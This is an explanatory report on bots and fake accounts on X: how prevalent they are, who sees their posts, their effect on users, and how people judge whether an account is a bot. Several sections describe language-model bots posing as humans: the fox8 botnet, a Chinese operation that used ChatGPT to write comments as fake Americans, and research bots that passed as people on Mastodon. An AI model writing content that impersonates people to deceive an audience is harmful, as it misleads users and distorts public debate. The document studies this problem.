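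Two of the researchers scored 450 of these accounts by hand from 0 (very unlikely to be a bot) to 5 (very likely). They looked for signs such as posting at fixed times or never replying to anyone, and spent about 15 minutes on each account. Their scores agreed closely on the 30 accounts they both scored. The researchers treated the 77 accounts (17%) that scored 3 or more as bots. These accounts wrote 109 of the group's 555 hateful tweets, which is 19.6%, although the figure in the paper is 22.6%.

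The researchers then trained a model on the hand scores and used it to score the remaining accounts. In the combined results, bots made up 10.6% of 1,747 accounts and wrote 10.8% of the hateful tweets. These figures are probably too low, despite the larger sample. The 450 hand-scored accounts were chosen to represent the whole group, so about 220 of the other 1,297 should also have been bots, but the model found only 108. It probably missed many because models like this one tend to pull extreme scores towards the average. In the hand-scored accounts alone, bots wrote about a fifth of the hateful tweets, which is likely to be more accurate if the researchers judged those accounts correctly.

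Some of those suspected bots may have been cyborgs, accounts run partly by a person and partly by software. About 44% of the suspected bots posted mainly Islamic prayers, and some Arabic-speaking users let an app post prayers or verses from the Quran for them. The hateful tweets on such an account may be written by its owner rather than posted by the app.

Albadi and colleagues also didn't score the 2,117 accounts that weren't mainly hateful, so it is unclear whether bots were more common among hateful accounts than among other accounts discussing religion. Within the hand-scored group, bots posted about 1.4 hateful tweets each and humans 1.2, which means the bots weren't posting hateful tweets in large volumes.

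Tonneau and colleagues estimate that someone who reads 200 Arabic tweets a day in chronological order sees a hateful one every two days. If bots wrote a fifth of the hateful tweets, and people saw bots' tweets as often as anyone else's, that reader would see a hateful tweet from a bot about once every ten days. The two studies behind this rough estimate cover different years, and one covers only religious hatred, so the true figure could be quite different.

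Bots' share of the views of hateful tweets also depends largely on whether they wrote any of the few that become popular. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets in the 2022 data had no likes, replies or reposts ten minutes after posting, while the top 1% received about half of all the engagement.

### Copied falsehoods

*Duplicating Deceit* (Shafin and Carbunar, 2025) found that 44 of 5,493 accounts that had tweeted false claims, or 0.8%, scored as bots. Shafin and Carbunar searched Twitter for copies of tweets that AltNews, an Indian fact-checking organisation, had identified as false in 433 reports. This gave them 7,053 tweets from 5,747 accounts. They then excluded accounts that were private, suspended or deleted, or that had posted the claim to debunk it, which left the 5,493.

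That figure is almost certainly too low, because an account counted as a bot only if it scored above 0.9 on both Botometer X's raw score and its complete automation probability, a rule meant to avoid mislabelling people. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test of an older version, a lower threshold of 0.76 missed four bots in five. If the stricter rule also missed four in five, the true share would be about 4%. Counting all 254 excluded accounts as bots too would raise it to about 8%. The search would also have missed accounts that Twitter had already suspended, but most of the accounts that could be found were probably human.

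Identical wording was a poor sign of automation among the accounts Shafin and Carbunar studied. They found 1,366 accounts that had each posted at least ten of the same tweets as another account. Only three of these scored as bots, while 86 had been verified before X began selling the badge and 163 had political affiliations, nearly all with India's two largest parties. People seem to have done most of the copying, whether or not a party organised it.

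The researchers checked 200 long-running groups of duplicate tweets and found 53 containing false claims that AltNews hadn't covered. The 209 tweets in those 53 groups had 128,658 likes, an average of more than 600 each.

Shao and colleagues found that bots posted 31% of the tweets linking to low-credibility articles but made up only 6% of the accounts that posted them, even with a much lower threshold of 0.5 for counting an account as a bot.

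### Posts made for money

In July 2023 X began sharing advertising revenue with people who post, paying them more when their posts got more views. This gave bot operators a reason to reply to very popular posts, where even a reply that makes no sense gets views from people scrolling past. Japanese users call the accounts that do this "impression zombies". After the earthquake in Ishikawa on 1 January 2024, some of these accounts posted fake requests for rescue.

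For *Impression Zombies* (2026), Uehara and Murayama collected 9,909 replies to 101 Japanese posts that had each received more than 50,000 likes within a day. At least two of four labellers judged 4,360 of the replies (44%) to be irrelevant or mechanical enough to come from an impression zombie. The researchers could still retrieve profiles for 5,497 of the 6,278 accounts and labelled 993 of those (18%) as zombies. If all the missing accounts were zombies too, the share would be 28%.

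The zombies averaged 43 posts a day, compared with 14 for other users, and those less than 500 days old averaged 87. Uehara and Murayama still think people are involved, because the zombies' activity rises and falls with the time of day and the day of the week. This is weak evidence, since an operator can schedule a program to post when most people are online. But a person could also paste 87 short replies in a day, so neither the posting rates nor the timing shows how many of these accounts are bots.

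The researchers could also have mislabelled some genuine users as zombies. The signs they looked for included a foreign-looking name, a profile in another language and a verification badge, which users needed to receive payments. A foreign fan who subscribes to X and replies through a translation tool could show all of these signs. The 44% figure for replies is more reliable because it depends on what the replies said, and the labellers agreed well (a kappa of 0.79). But it comes from threads that were among the most attractive to zombies on the Japanese-language part of X, so zombies probably make up a much smaller share of ordinary threads.

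Automation was clearer in a campaign that advertised illegal abuse material between June 2024 and March 2025. *Just in Plain Sight* collected 225,248 of the campaign's posts from 1,616 accounts, and counted an account as automated if it had made two of these posts within 60 seconds of each other. By this measure, 731 accounts (45%) were automated, and they made 223,980 of the posts (99.4%).

This rule is more likely to count frequent posters as automated, because they have far more chances to post twice within a minute. A person can also post twice in a minute. But the automated accounts averaged 306 posts each and the other 885 made only 1,268 between them, so a few mistakes would barely change the result. Most of the posts got no likes or reposts. The 99.4% applies only to this campaign, because the researchers collected posts by looking for signs of it.

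### Why spam seems more automated than hate

The table puts these results together, with the bot shares calculated from each study's own counts.

| Material | Accounts | Posts | What counted as automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims copied in India | 0.8% of 5,493 | not given | Above 0.9 on two Botometer scores |
| Religious hatred in Arabic | 17% of 450 | 20% of 555 | At least 3 out of 5, scored by hand |
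| Replies posted for views in Japan | 18% of 5,497 | 44% of 9,909 | Irrelevant or mechanical replies, possibly by people |
| Advertising for illegal material | 45% of 1,616 | 99.4% of 225,248 | Two posts within 60 seconds |

Money is one plausible explanation for the pattern. Someone who earns a little from each view or customer gains from every extra post, and software makes extra posts almost free. People insult other religions and repeat their party's false claims without being paid, so an operator has less to gain by automating such posts.

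The definition of automation also varies between studies, and the lowest share comes from the strictest definition. Shafin and Carbunar collected up to 3,200 recent tweets from each account. Under the 60-second rule, one pair of tweets posted close together would have been enough to classify a busy party supporter as a bot, and the Indian share might have been far above 0.8%.

A comparison within one dataset avoids this problem. Tonneau and colleagues described the accounts behind different kinds of tweet, though they didn't classify accounts as bots. Within five months, Twitter had suspended 33% of the accounts that posted a scam or adult content. The typical suspended account in this group was 279 days old, had 22 followers and had posted about 50 other tweets on the day of the study. Twitter had suspended only 9% of the accounts that posted hate. The typical account in the other 91% was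 more than two years old, had 275 followers and posted 18 other tweets that day, much like the accounts that posted neutral tweets.

This fits the idea that people write most hate while bots post much of the spam, though a new account with few followers can belong to a person. Twitter didn't necessarily remove scams only because the accounts looked automated. Scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones after adjusting for ordinary account details, and still 27.5 points more likely after adjusting for posting rate and the ratio of followers to accounts followed.

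Spam also disappears faster than hate, so data collected late distorts comparisons between them. Five months after posting, 56% of scam tweets were gone, compared with 20% of hateful ones. If bots post more of the scams, late data would understate the bots' share of all harmful posts.

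## Networks known to be fake and the audience they reached

Investigators sometimes know that a group of accounts is fake without using a bot classifier, because a platform traced the accounts to one operator, the operator made a revealing mistake, or researchers hired the accounts themselves. Humans mislabelled as bots distort many bot counts, but they are a much smaller problem in these cases. The evidence covers only networks that someone detected or hired, however, and several of the largest had almost no audience.

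### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

The most thorough study of who could have seen a fake network's posts is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The agency posed as Americans on Twitter before the 2016 presidential election. The study used a panel of 1,496 Americans who shared their Twitter account names and answered surveys during the election campaign. News reports and researchers have described the agency as a "troll factory" where employees ran many accounts by hand, so the results apply to inauthentic accounts, many of which weren't bots.

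The researchers listed the accounts each respondent followed and collected everything those accounts posted or retweeted in the eight months before the election, about 1.2 billion posts. They counted one exposure for each of these posts that came from an account on Twitter's published lists of foreign influence operations.

This measures what people could have seen. The 1.2 billion posts average roughly 3,500 a day per respondent, far more than anyone reads, so respondents must have missed most of them. The method also leaves out posts that reached people in other ways, such as through a search or a reply from a stranger.

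By this measure, 63% of respondents were exposed to at least one post from the Russian accounts, which would correspond to about 32 million American users. Most of them were exposed to very few. The table compares these accounts with two ordinary sources of political posts.

| Source of posts | Average per respondent per day, last month of campaign | Share of exposures that went to the most exposed 1% |
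|---|---|---|
| National news media | 106 | 24% |
| US politicians | 35 | 37% |
| Russian agency | 4 | 70% |

The most exposed tenth of respondents accounted for 98% of exposures to Russian posts. Based on the study's totals, the other nine-tenths averaged only about 10 Russian posts each over eight months. The 70% figure for the most exposed 1% is uncertain because that group was only 15 people, and a different sample could have given a noticeably different result.

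Most exposures came from retweets by ordinary accounts that respondents followed, and by election day these retweets made up 75% to 80% of exposures. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents. The agency's posts therefore went mainly to people who already favoured Donald Trump, whom it is thought to have supported.

Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers in April 2016 with their answers just before the election. Respondents described their ideology and their positions on eight issues, such as the border wall, and said where they thought Trump and Hillary Clinton stood on each. Those with more Russian posts in their timelines didn't move towards Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, the data ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which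 researchers usually consider small.

The result for voting is less precise. Exposure lowered the vote for Trump by an estimated 0.18 percentage points, but the 90% interval runs from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, so the survey alone can't exclude an effect large enough to matter in a very close state. Exposure was concentrated among committed Republicans, which makes such an effect unlikely. That concentration also means that the estimates depend mostly on a few heavily exposed people and would not reliably predict how the same posts would affect undecided voters.

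### The data-centre farm of August 2026

On 27 August 2026 X announced that it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted on American AI and energy policy, claiming, for example, that AI data centres were driving up household electricity bills, according to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (2026). X didn't say how many people had seen the posts or what the other accounts were doing.

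Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, looked for the posts by searching for an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots in a Clemson system that keeps data from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, which relies on an interview he gave to Business Insider. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 accounts had received no engagement. Linvill concluded that "no real humans saw these posts".

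That goes slightly too far, because people can see a post without liking it or replying. In the illegal advertising campaign on X, posts by accounts less than a week old averaged about 85 views, though most of the campaign's posts got no likes or reposts. If all 200 data-centre accounts had each posted three times and averaged the same number of views, their posts would have had about 51,000 views in total, compared with 3.2 million for X's announcement about the accounts.

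Linvill's search also covered only one hashtag, and 59 accounts are less than a third of the 200. Some evidence about the wider operation comes from OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), which in June had described a group of ChatGPT users whom Linvill considers clearly connected to the farm. They were probably employees of a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT in Chinese for English comments and comic strips to post as if they were Americans. They also asked for code to automate logging in and managing interactions, so some of the accounts may have been cyborgs. According to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, OpenAI found no evidence that the posts had spread much beyond the operation's own accounts.

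The operation is a poor explanation for Americans' opposition to data centres, although some coverage suggested otherwise. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) itself cites University of Pennsylvania surveys in which opposition to new data centres nearby rose 12 points, to 61%, from February and March to early August. Every post Linvill found predates the first survey. He had also looked for Chinese activity on the subject before X's announcement, and told Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) in June that he hadn't found much.

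Musk has a financial interest in the debate because his AI businesses need data centres. That doesn't make the accounts genuine, but it is a good reason to want figures for their reach. DiResta complains that politicians had already exaggerated 200 accounts within a larger network into 200,000 accounts manufacturing opposition. If she is right, they overstated the number of accounts a thousandfold, and even the correct number wouldn't show who saw the posts.

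In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. It linked three of the networks to China and three to Iran. DiResta's team at Stanford and another research group found 705,864 tweets in the data, of which 592,333 (84%) had no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements. DiResta helped to run this kind of research and has an interest in defending it, but the counts come from data that Twitter supplied.

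### A botnet found through ChatGPT's refusals

The fox8 botnet used ChatGPT several years before the data-centre farm, and researchers found it because its operator didn't filter out the chatbot's refusals. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it between October 2022 and April 2023. They checked 100 of these by hand. About 76 seemed to be people sharing ChatGPT's answers, and the rest looked like bots. Several of the bots kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, so the researchers picked out all 1,140 accounts that did this and found strong signs that they belonged to one network.

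If 24% of the 9,112 accounts were bots, there were about 2,200 bots, roughly half of them outside fox8. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the search found many bots the study didn't examine. The search would have missed bots whose operators filtered out refusals.

The fox8 accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency and the three websites, which copied articles from real news outlets and urged visitors to install suspicious software. The accounts had 74 followers each on average, about 14 of whom were other fox8 accounts. The other 60 may have included people, but a tweet wouldn't have reached many of them. The potential audience was somewhat larger than the follower counts, because 36% of the bots' tweets were replies, which can reach people who don't follow the account. Yang and Menczer had no view counts, so they couldn't measure how many people saw the tweets.

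Neither Botometer nor a detector of AI-written text could have shown how common such bots were. Botometer, which was trained before ChatGPT appeared, scored almost all of them as human. The text detector, at the threshold the researchers used, labelled 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts as bots. When the researchers examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Some of the others had scored high because they had posted little more than "thank you" or "amen".

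The refusals are also a misleading sample of what the bots posted. Of 1,205 tweets that revealed their source, 81% were refusals to write something harmful, hateful or negative. As Yang and Menczer point out, ChatGPT refuses harmful requests much more often than harmless ones. The 81% therefore doesn't show that abuse was the botnet's main purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of an operator's requests ask for abuse, and that the chatbot refuses 20% of those and 0.2% of the rest. Requests for abuse would then cause 84% of the refusals, even if the botnet posted mostly cryptocurrency promotion.

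### Bots that reply to keywords

A bot can reach people without having followers by replying directly to strangers. *TBTrackerX* (Akhtar, Masood and colleagues, 2026) studied "trigger bots", which watch X for certain words and reply to people who use them. In March 2024 the researchers ran a bait account that posted short messages such as a request for help with a cryptocurrency wallet. Using ten keywords, they attracted 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts in 30 days. Most of these accounts posed as technical support, sold illicit products or promised fake giveaways. The researchers classed another 247, which offered services such as logo design, as benign.

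Replying to a bait post doesn't prove that an account is automated, since a person could search for the same words a bot would. Three people therefore examined the accounts that were still active and judged 96% of them to be bots. Replies in the same campaign usually had nearly the same meaning but few words in common, so software that looks for duplicate text would have missed many of them.

The researchers collected up to 100 recent replies from each account to learn who else the accounts had contacted. These replies went to more than 84,000 users, about 74,000 of whom had received replies from the malicious accounts. The total number contacted was probably higher, because some accounts had sent more than 100 replies. But some recipients may have been other bots, and X may have hidden some replies, so these figures don't show how many people saw a message.

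Even so, a reply to someone who has just asked for help is more likely to reach a person than a post on an account that nobody follows. That person is also more likely to have money to lose, because people who ask about a cryptocurrency wallet usually own one. Akhtar and colleagues cite earlier research that found fake support accounts had stolen at least 38.4 bitcoin. Scams like these could do serious harm even with a tiny share of all views on X, so total exposure is a poor measure of that harm.

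Follower counts were a particularly poor measure of the fake support accounts' audience. Many of the followers were also inauthentic. A typical inauthentic follower had posted only about once and followed nearly 250 of the fake support accounts, so adding up the follower counts would have counted it many times.

By December 2024 X had suspended 67% of the fake support accounts, 65% of the giveaway accounts and 57% of those selling illicit products. Another 640 malicious accounts were still active nine months after the researchers found them. These figures help show how many such bots X misses, because the researchers found the accounts themselves instead of starting from a list of suspensions. They cover only bots that respond to these keywords, and X's enforcement may have changed since.

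### Buying fake engagement

Researchers can also find fake accounts by hiring them. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, has done this regularly since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes its latest test, which ran between September and November 2025. The researchers created 126 non-political posts on seven platforms and bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers from commercial sellers. The sellers used 30,011 fake accounts to deliver them, and the experiment cost a few hundred euros.

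X removed more of the fake accounts and engagement than most other platforms did. The table compares it with three of them.

| | X | YouTube | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts removed after five weeks | 82% | 55% | 39% | 22% |
| Fake engagement still present after four weeks | 43% | 56% | 79% | 84% |

According to the study's summary, X removed only about half of the fake accounts, but the main text gives 82%. The 82% is probably right, because it is consistent with the study's average of 50.4% across all seven platforms. X has also improved, with 83% of the fake engagement still present after four weeks in the 2021 test and 62% in 2024.

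Almost all of this came from X's own detection. When the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, X removed only 2.5% of them within five days. This suggests that reporting a fake account on X has little effect, although the reported accounts were probably harder cases. The reports came five weeks after the purchase, when X had already removed the accounts it found easiest to detect.

Fake likes can make a post look popular as soon as they arrive, so delivery speed matters. Within three days, sellers had delivered about 76.5% of what the researchers ordered across the seven platforms, down from about 96% in 2024. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues describe delivery on X as moderately fast and treat slower delivery as a sign of better defences. But if a platform takes four weeks to remove fake likes, most people will have seen the post long before then. The removal figures therefore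 overstate how well X keeps fake engagement from affecting what people see.

X was the most expensive platform on which to buy a standard basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 100 followers and 1,000 views. Even so, fake accounts on X cost only about one euro cent each, and €10 bought 156,000 views. Bought views are a serious problem for research on exposure, because a researcher who relies on public view counts could report a large audience for a post that almost nobody read.

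The team bought fake accounts, used them to place advertisements on five platforms including X, and received 206,234 views for €130. Each view cost about ten times as much as a bought view on X, but more of these views probably came from people, because the platforms' own advertising systems delivered them. The advertisements received only 200 likes. Someone running a fake account with no followers can therefore pay to put a message in front of people, and studies that track only retweets or followers would miss most of this exposure.

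The sellers also used these accounts for other customers. Most of what the accounts promoted was commercial, including cryptocurrency scams. On X, some also reposted criticism of the EU's Digital Services Act and Joe Biden's administration, and praise for China's armed forces. The reposts don't show who paid for them, or whether anyone did, since sellers may have their accounts share popular posts to look ordinary. The experiment covers only services that anyone can buy. A government or company that runs its own accounts may protect them more carefully, and X might remove fewer of them.

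### Networks that nobody catches

Exposed networks have low engagement partly because platforms suspend some of them early. The data-centre accounts that Linvill found had only two or three posts each when X suspended them. Their lack of an audience is therefore poor evidence of how many people they would have reached if X had left them alone.

Studying only the fake networks that investigators catch can also leave out most of the views. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 clumsy networks get 1,000 views each and 10 skilful ones get a million each. If investigators catch 80% of the clumsy networks and 10% of the skilful ones, they will have 73 networks to study, 72 of which had almost no audience. They could truthfully report that nearly every network they examined had failed. But those 73 networks would account for only about 11% of all the views, because nine of the ten skilful networks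 are missing. The bias could run the other way if investigators mostly notice networks that attract attention.

Only 1% of the Russian agency's accounts supplied 89% of its posts in respondents' timelines. Eady and colleagues relied on Twitter's lists of accounts and couldn't check how the company had compiled them. If Twitter missed even a few of the most successful accounts, the study could have greatly underestimated exposure. But only a very large omission would close the gap with the news media, whose posts were about 25 times as common.

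Fake accounts that join existing conversations may be harder to find and more widely seen. In a chapter of the NATO study, Cyabra, which sells fake-account detection, describes fake accounts commenting under posts by journalists and influencers instead of posting mainly for one another. A comment under a popular post can reach that post's audience, much as Japan's "impression zombies" do. Of 3,622 profiles discussing Russia's drone incursion into Poland in September 2025, Cyabra classified 22% as inauthentic. As with its earlier estimates, it gives no error rate.

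Sharing data between platforms can reveal networks that one company has missed. Stanford researchers followed up on accounts exposed by Meta, the owner of Facebook, and found a related Chinese network on X. It too had attracted minimal engagement and few views, according to Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*. X had suspended all but one of the identified accounts by May 2024, but the researchers also saw a broader group of similar accounts. DiResta writes that X had by then largely withdrawn from arrangements for sharing such information between companies. Outsiders now depend more on X's own announcements, and the one in August 2026 named no accounts they could examine.

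## Effects of contact with bots on people

People can scroll past a bot's post without being affected by it, so even perfect view counts wouldn't measure how much harm bots do. The most direct evidence is a study that compared Twitter users who had contact with bots during a series of climate protests with users who didn't. The study reports that bots made people more negative, but most of the measured effect comes from a change in the users who had no contact.

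### Climate activists who replied to bots

Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024), in *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, studied tweets about the protest group Extinction Rebellion from 18 November to 10 December 2019. They counted an account as a bot if Botometer's complete automation probability for it was at least 0.65 and at least one of their own classifiers also classified it as one. By this rule, 48% of accounts were bots. They repeated the analysis with thresholds of 0.70 and 0.75.

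One study compared 303 people who had replied to or quoted a bot's tweet with 184 who had joined the discussion without doing either. The second group was chosen to resemble the first on ten profile measures, such as followers, total tweets, likes given and how fast these had grown. Software scored the sentiment of each person's tweets from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive) for the 30 days before and after the contact.

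Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the matched group's change from the exposed group's change. This removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as bad news about the climate. They found that sentiment fell by 0.09 to 0.11, depending on the threshold and on what else they adjusted for. The averages below follow from their simplest model, with the 0.65 threshold.

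| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied to or quoted a bot | −0.022 | −0.039 | −0.017 |
| Matched, no such contact | −0.121 | −0.026 | +0.095 |
| Difference | | | −0.112 |

The mood of people who had contact with bots hardly changed. The matched group started out more negative and became more positive, and the two groups ended up almost level. Contact with bots worsened people's mood by 0.112 only if their mood would otherwise have improved as much as the matched group's did. That is doubtful, because the groups were already about 0.1 apart before the contact. The matched group may have had an unusually negative month and then returned to normal.

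The same problem affects the finding that bots had the strongest effect on people with neutral views of the protests. The estimated effect was −0.236, but matched neutral users who had no contact with bots became more positive by 0.267. Neutral users who had contact with bots therefore also became more positive, by about 0.03.

Li and colleagues matched people on their profiles but not on their earlier sentiment, their opinion of the protests or the arguments they were already having, any of which could explain the difference. Someone who replies to a stranger's tweet about a protest may be in a more quarrelsome mood than someone who doesn't, whether or not the stranger is a bot. The published matching formula also doesn't put the ten measures on a common scale, so a gap of a few thousand likes would outweigh any difference in the ratio of followers to accounts followed.

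Many of the supposed bots were also borderline. Accounts above the 0.75 threshold wrote 33% of the messages, but those above 0.80 wrote only 11%. If many accounts between those thresholds were human, the study partly measured what happens after people reply to other people.

The evidence suggests that bots didn't reduce engagement. People tweeted more after contact with bots that Botometer classed as faking grassroots political support, although the increase wasn't statistically significant at the 0.75 Botometer threshold. There was no clear shift in attitudes either, based on ChatGPT's ratings of each person's support for the protests in their tweets before and after contact. Among people who had contact with bots, 7% switched sides and 9% became more neutral, compared with 6% and 10% of the matched group. Eady and colleagues likewise found no shift in attitudes among people with more Russian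 posts in their timelines.

The team also examined four bursts of tweeting, one of which followed a protest that interrupted a Harvard–Yale football game. They found that bots' activity helped to predict how much humans would tweet roughly half an hour later, but with the 0.75 threshold this was true of only two of the four bursts. The finding doesn't establish that bots caused the human tweets, because bots and people may react to the same news at different speeds.

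### A randomised test of hostile posts

A randomised experiment avoids the matching problem because what each person sees is assigned at random. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes one conducted on X during the 2024 US election campaign. It varied how many hostile political posts people saw, regardless of whether a person or a bot had written them.

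The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that could rearrange X's "For You" feed before they saw it. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension moved these posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others' for a week. Each of these two groups had its own control group, whose feeds stayed unchanged.

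| Compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party (0–100), after the week | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of growing hostility between the American parties. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the group that saw fewer hostile posts. The effects on anger and sadness no longer appeared in a survey after the experiment, and the researchers didn't test how long the change in warmth lasted. They found no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. The participants were partisans who used X in a web browser and whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts,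 so the effect on other users could be smaller.

The result would apply to bots only if people saw the bots' posts in their feeds. X had already selected every hostile post in the experiment for someone's feed, whereas many bots' posts get almost no views. The bots' posts would also have to be as hostile as the ones the model flagged. Stella and colleagues found that bots in the Catalan discussion mostly promoted news headlines, which might not be that hostile. Finally, without the bots, people would have to see milder posts rather than equally hostile ones by humans.

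Even if all this is true, the effect of bots alone could be too small for such an experiment to detect. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which 10.6%, or about 17, were hostile by this definition. Suppose that bots wrote 5% of those hostile posts or got them into the feed by reposting them. If the effect is proportional to exposure, removing them would raise warmth by about 0.1 degrees, based on the group that saw fewer hostile posts, or 0.5 degrees, based on the group that saw more. The researchers recruited enough people to detect an effect of about 2 degrees. Detecting half a degree would take about 16 times as many.

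Readers may also react differently to a bot's post than to a person's. An insult may hurt less if the reader thinks software wrote it, so the effect may depend on whether people can tell bots from humans.

### Can people recognise a bot?

In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) put students and bots together on a private server running Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. They created 30 bots by giving ten invented personalities to each of three language models: GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. In three rounds of four days each, the bots and students discussed news posts about world politics. The students knew that bots were present but not how many. Afterwards, the students marked which of a random half of the accounts they thought were bots. The 26 students, some of whom took part twice, submitted 36 forms and correctly judged 42% of the accounts.

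The score depends heavily on the mix of accounts, so a result below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that students did worse than guessing. Each round had 30 bots and an average of 12 humans. Students ticked the accounts they thought were bots, and every unticked account counted as a "human" verdict. Ticking no accounts would have scored about 29%, and ticking all of them about 71%. The results for the separate models imply that students recognised about 23% of the bots and wrongly suspected about 9% of the humans, so they were more likely to tick a bot than a person.

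If X users had the same error rates and 5% of the accounts they met were bots, only about 12% of the accounts they suspected would be bots. The rest would be false positives, which are also a problem with some bot classifiers.

A bot's personality affected how easily students spotted it far more than its language model did. Students said they looked for perfect grammar, rigid structure, odd analogies and too many emojis and hashtags. Two differences from X could have made bots harder to spot. Accounts had no photographs or biographies, and the students, like the bots, had to play invented characters, so they may have sounded less natural than usual.

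*Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger follow-up that gave participants less information. It showed 1,095 adults two threads from the first experiment, with five replies in each, and asked them to pick out the bots' replies. They were right 42% of the time, the same rate as in the first experiment. Two people got all ten replies right, and 54 got every reply in a thread right. Coin tosses would have produced about one person with ten correct answers and 67 with at least one perfect thread.

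Participants felt less comfortable reading the replies they thought bots had written. Suspecting a bot may make a message unpleasant to read. But participants rated their comfort after deciding which replies came from bots, so they may equally have suspected the replies that already made them uncomfortable.

The models in both experiments date from 2023. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) tested entire group discussions in the style of Reddit, and people failed to identify the human conversation in 39% of cases. Longer conversations weren't significantly easier to judge. Participants noticed that the AI users were too polite, rarely swore and agreed with one another too much. An operator who wants a bot to start political arguments would probably instruct it not to behave this way, so these clues may help little on X.

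### Whom people suspect

Outside experiments, people who suspected a bot could look the account up on Botometer's public website. Elmas analysed the records of these searches from September 2020 to June 2023. After removing automated bulk searches, he had 1.18 million searches covering 834,749 accounts. He compared these accounts with others that had tweeted during the same period.

| | Checked accounts | Other accounts |
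|---|---|---|
| Median age | 1,418 days | 728 days |
| Median followers | 591 | 154 |
| Median tweets since joining | 6,461 | 3,993 |
| At most 30 days old | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Name ending in a long string of digits | 9.6% | 8.8% |

The accounts people suspected were therefore typically established and busy, rather than new with automatically generated names. Accounts about politics, cryptocurrency or promotions were overrepresented, while fans of Korean pop music were underrepresented, although many of them post often and repetitively under pseudonyms. People may be more likely to suspect accounts that argue for or sell something. They may also see more of these accounts, since Botometer's users mostly checked accounts that tweeted in English.

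Only 16.5% of the checked accounts had a Botometer bot score of 0.8 or more, while 31.5% scored 0.2 or less. Botometer makes errors, so it is impossible to say how many suspicions were correct.

The largest surge of suspicion about one account came on 5 August 2022, when 217 users checked Musk's account during the week his countersuit against Twitter dominated the news. The busiest month for checks overall was January 2023, after he had bought the company. Many people that month checked a group of obscure accounts with digits in their names, and they seemed to be looking for spam bots rather than reacting to Musk.

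Suspicion seems more reliable when several people share it. Elmas identified 801 accounts that at least five users had checked on the same day. By August 2026, X had suspended 22% of them, compared with an estimated 13% of all checked accounts. The gap remained after he adjusted for bot score, followers and political content. But X suspends accounts for many reasons besides automation, and people who suspect an account may also report it. On the days of these surges in checks, the accounts that mostly wrote replies had the lowest bot scores. Elmas suggests that when many people check an account that argues a lot, the account usually belongs to a human.

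### "Bot" as an insult

Many people publicly accuse accounts of being bots instead of checking them. *You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023) analyzed 22.3 million English replies on Twitter from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot". The researchers trained a language model on 2,000 labelled examples to identify replies in which one user accused another of being a bot, and it found about 9.1 million. Accusations made up an average of 17% of each year's collected replies before 2017 and 46% from 2017 on.

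The meaning of "bot" changed at about the same time. Until 2016, the words used most similarly to "bot" in accusations included "software", "script" and "program". From 2017 they included "troll", "idiot" and "paid", and "Russian" appeared in 2018 and "Chinese" in 2021. In the early years, people often made the accusation in response to repetitive greetings or standard replies from customer-service accounts. By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of tweets that drew accusations were about political subjects such as vaccination and the US election.

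Assenmacher and colleagues also ran Botometer on 13,638 accounts that at least two users had directly accused of being bots. Accounts accused before 2017 had much higher bot scores than those accused later. This is weaker evidence than the change in vocabulary, because the researchers obtained the scores years after the early accusations. Some of those accounts had probably gone quiet by then, and Botometer often gives dormant accounts high scores. Suspended accounts were missing from the data, so accusers may have been right more often than the scores suggest.

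In a sample of 2,670 cases where one American user accused another of being a bot, the accuser was on the left and the accused on the right in most cases. Left-leaning users also accused one another, while right-leaning users seldom did. The researchers argue that calling someone a bot has become a way to deny that they are a person with an opinion worth answering. Their data don't show how the accusations affect the people accused, or whether bystanders believe them.

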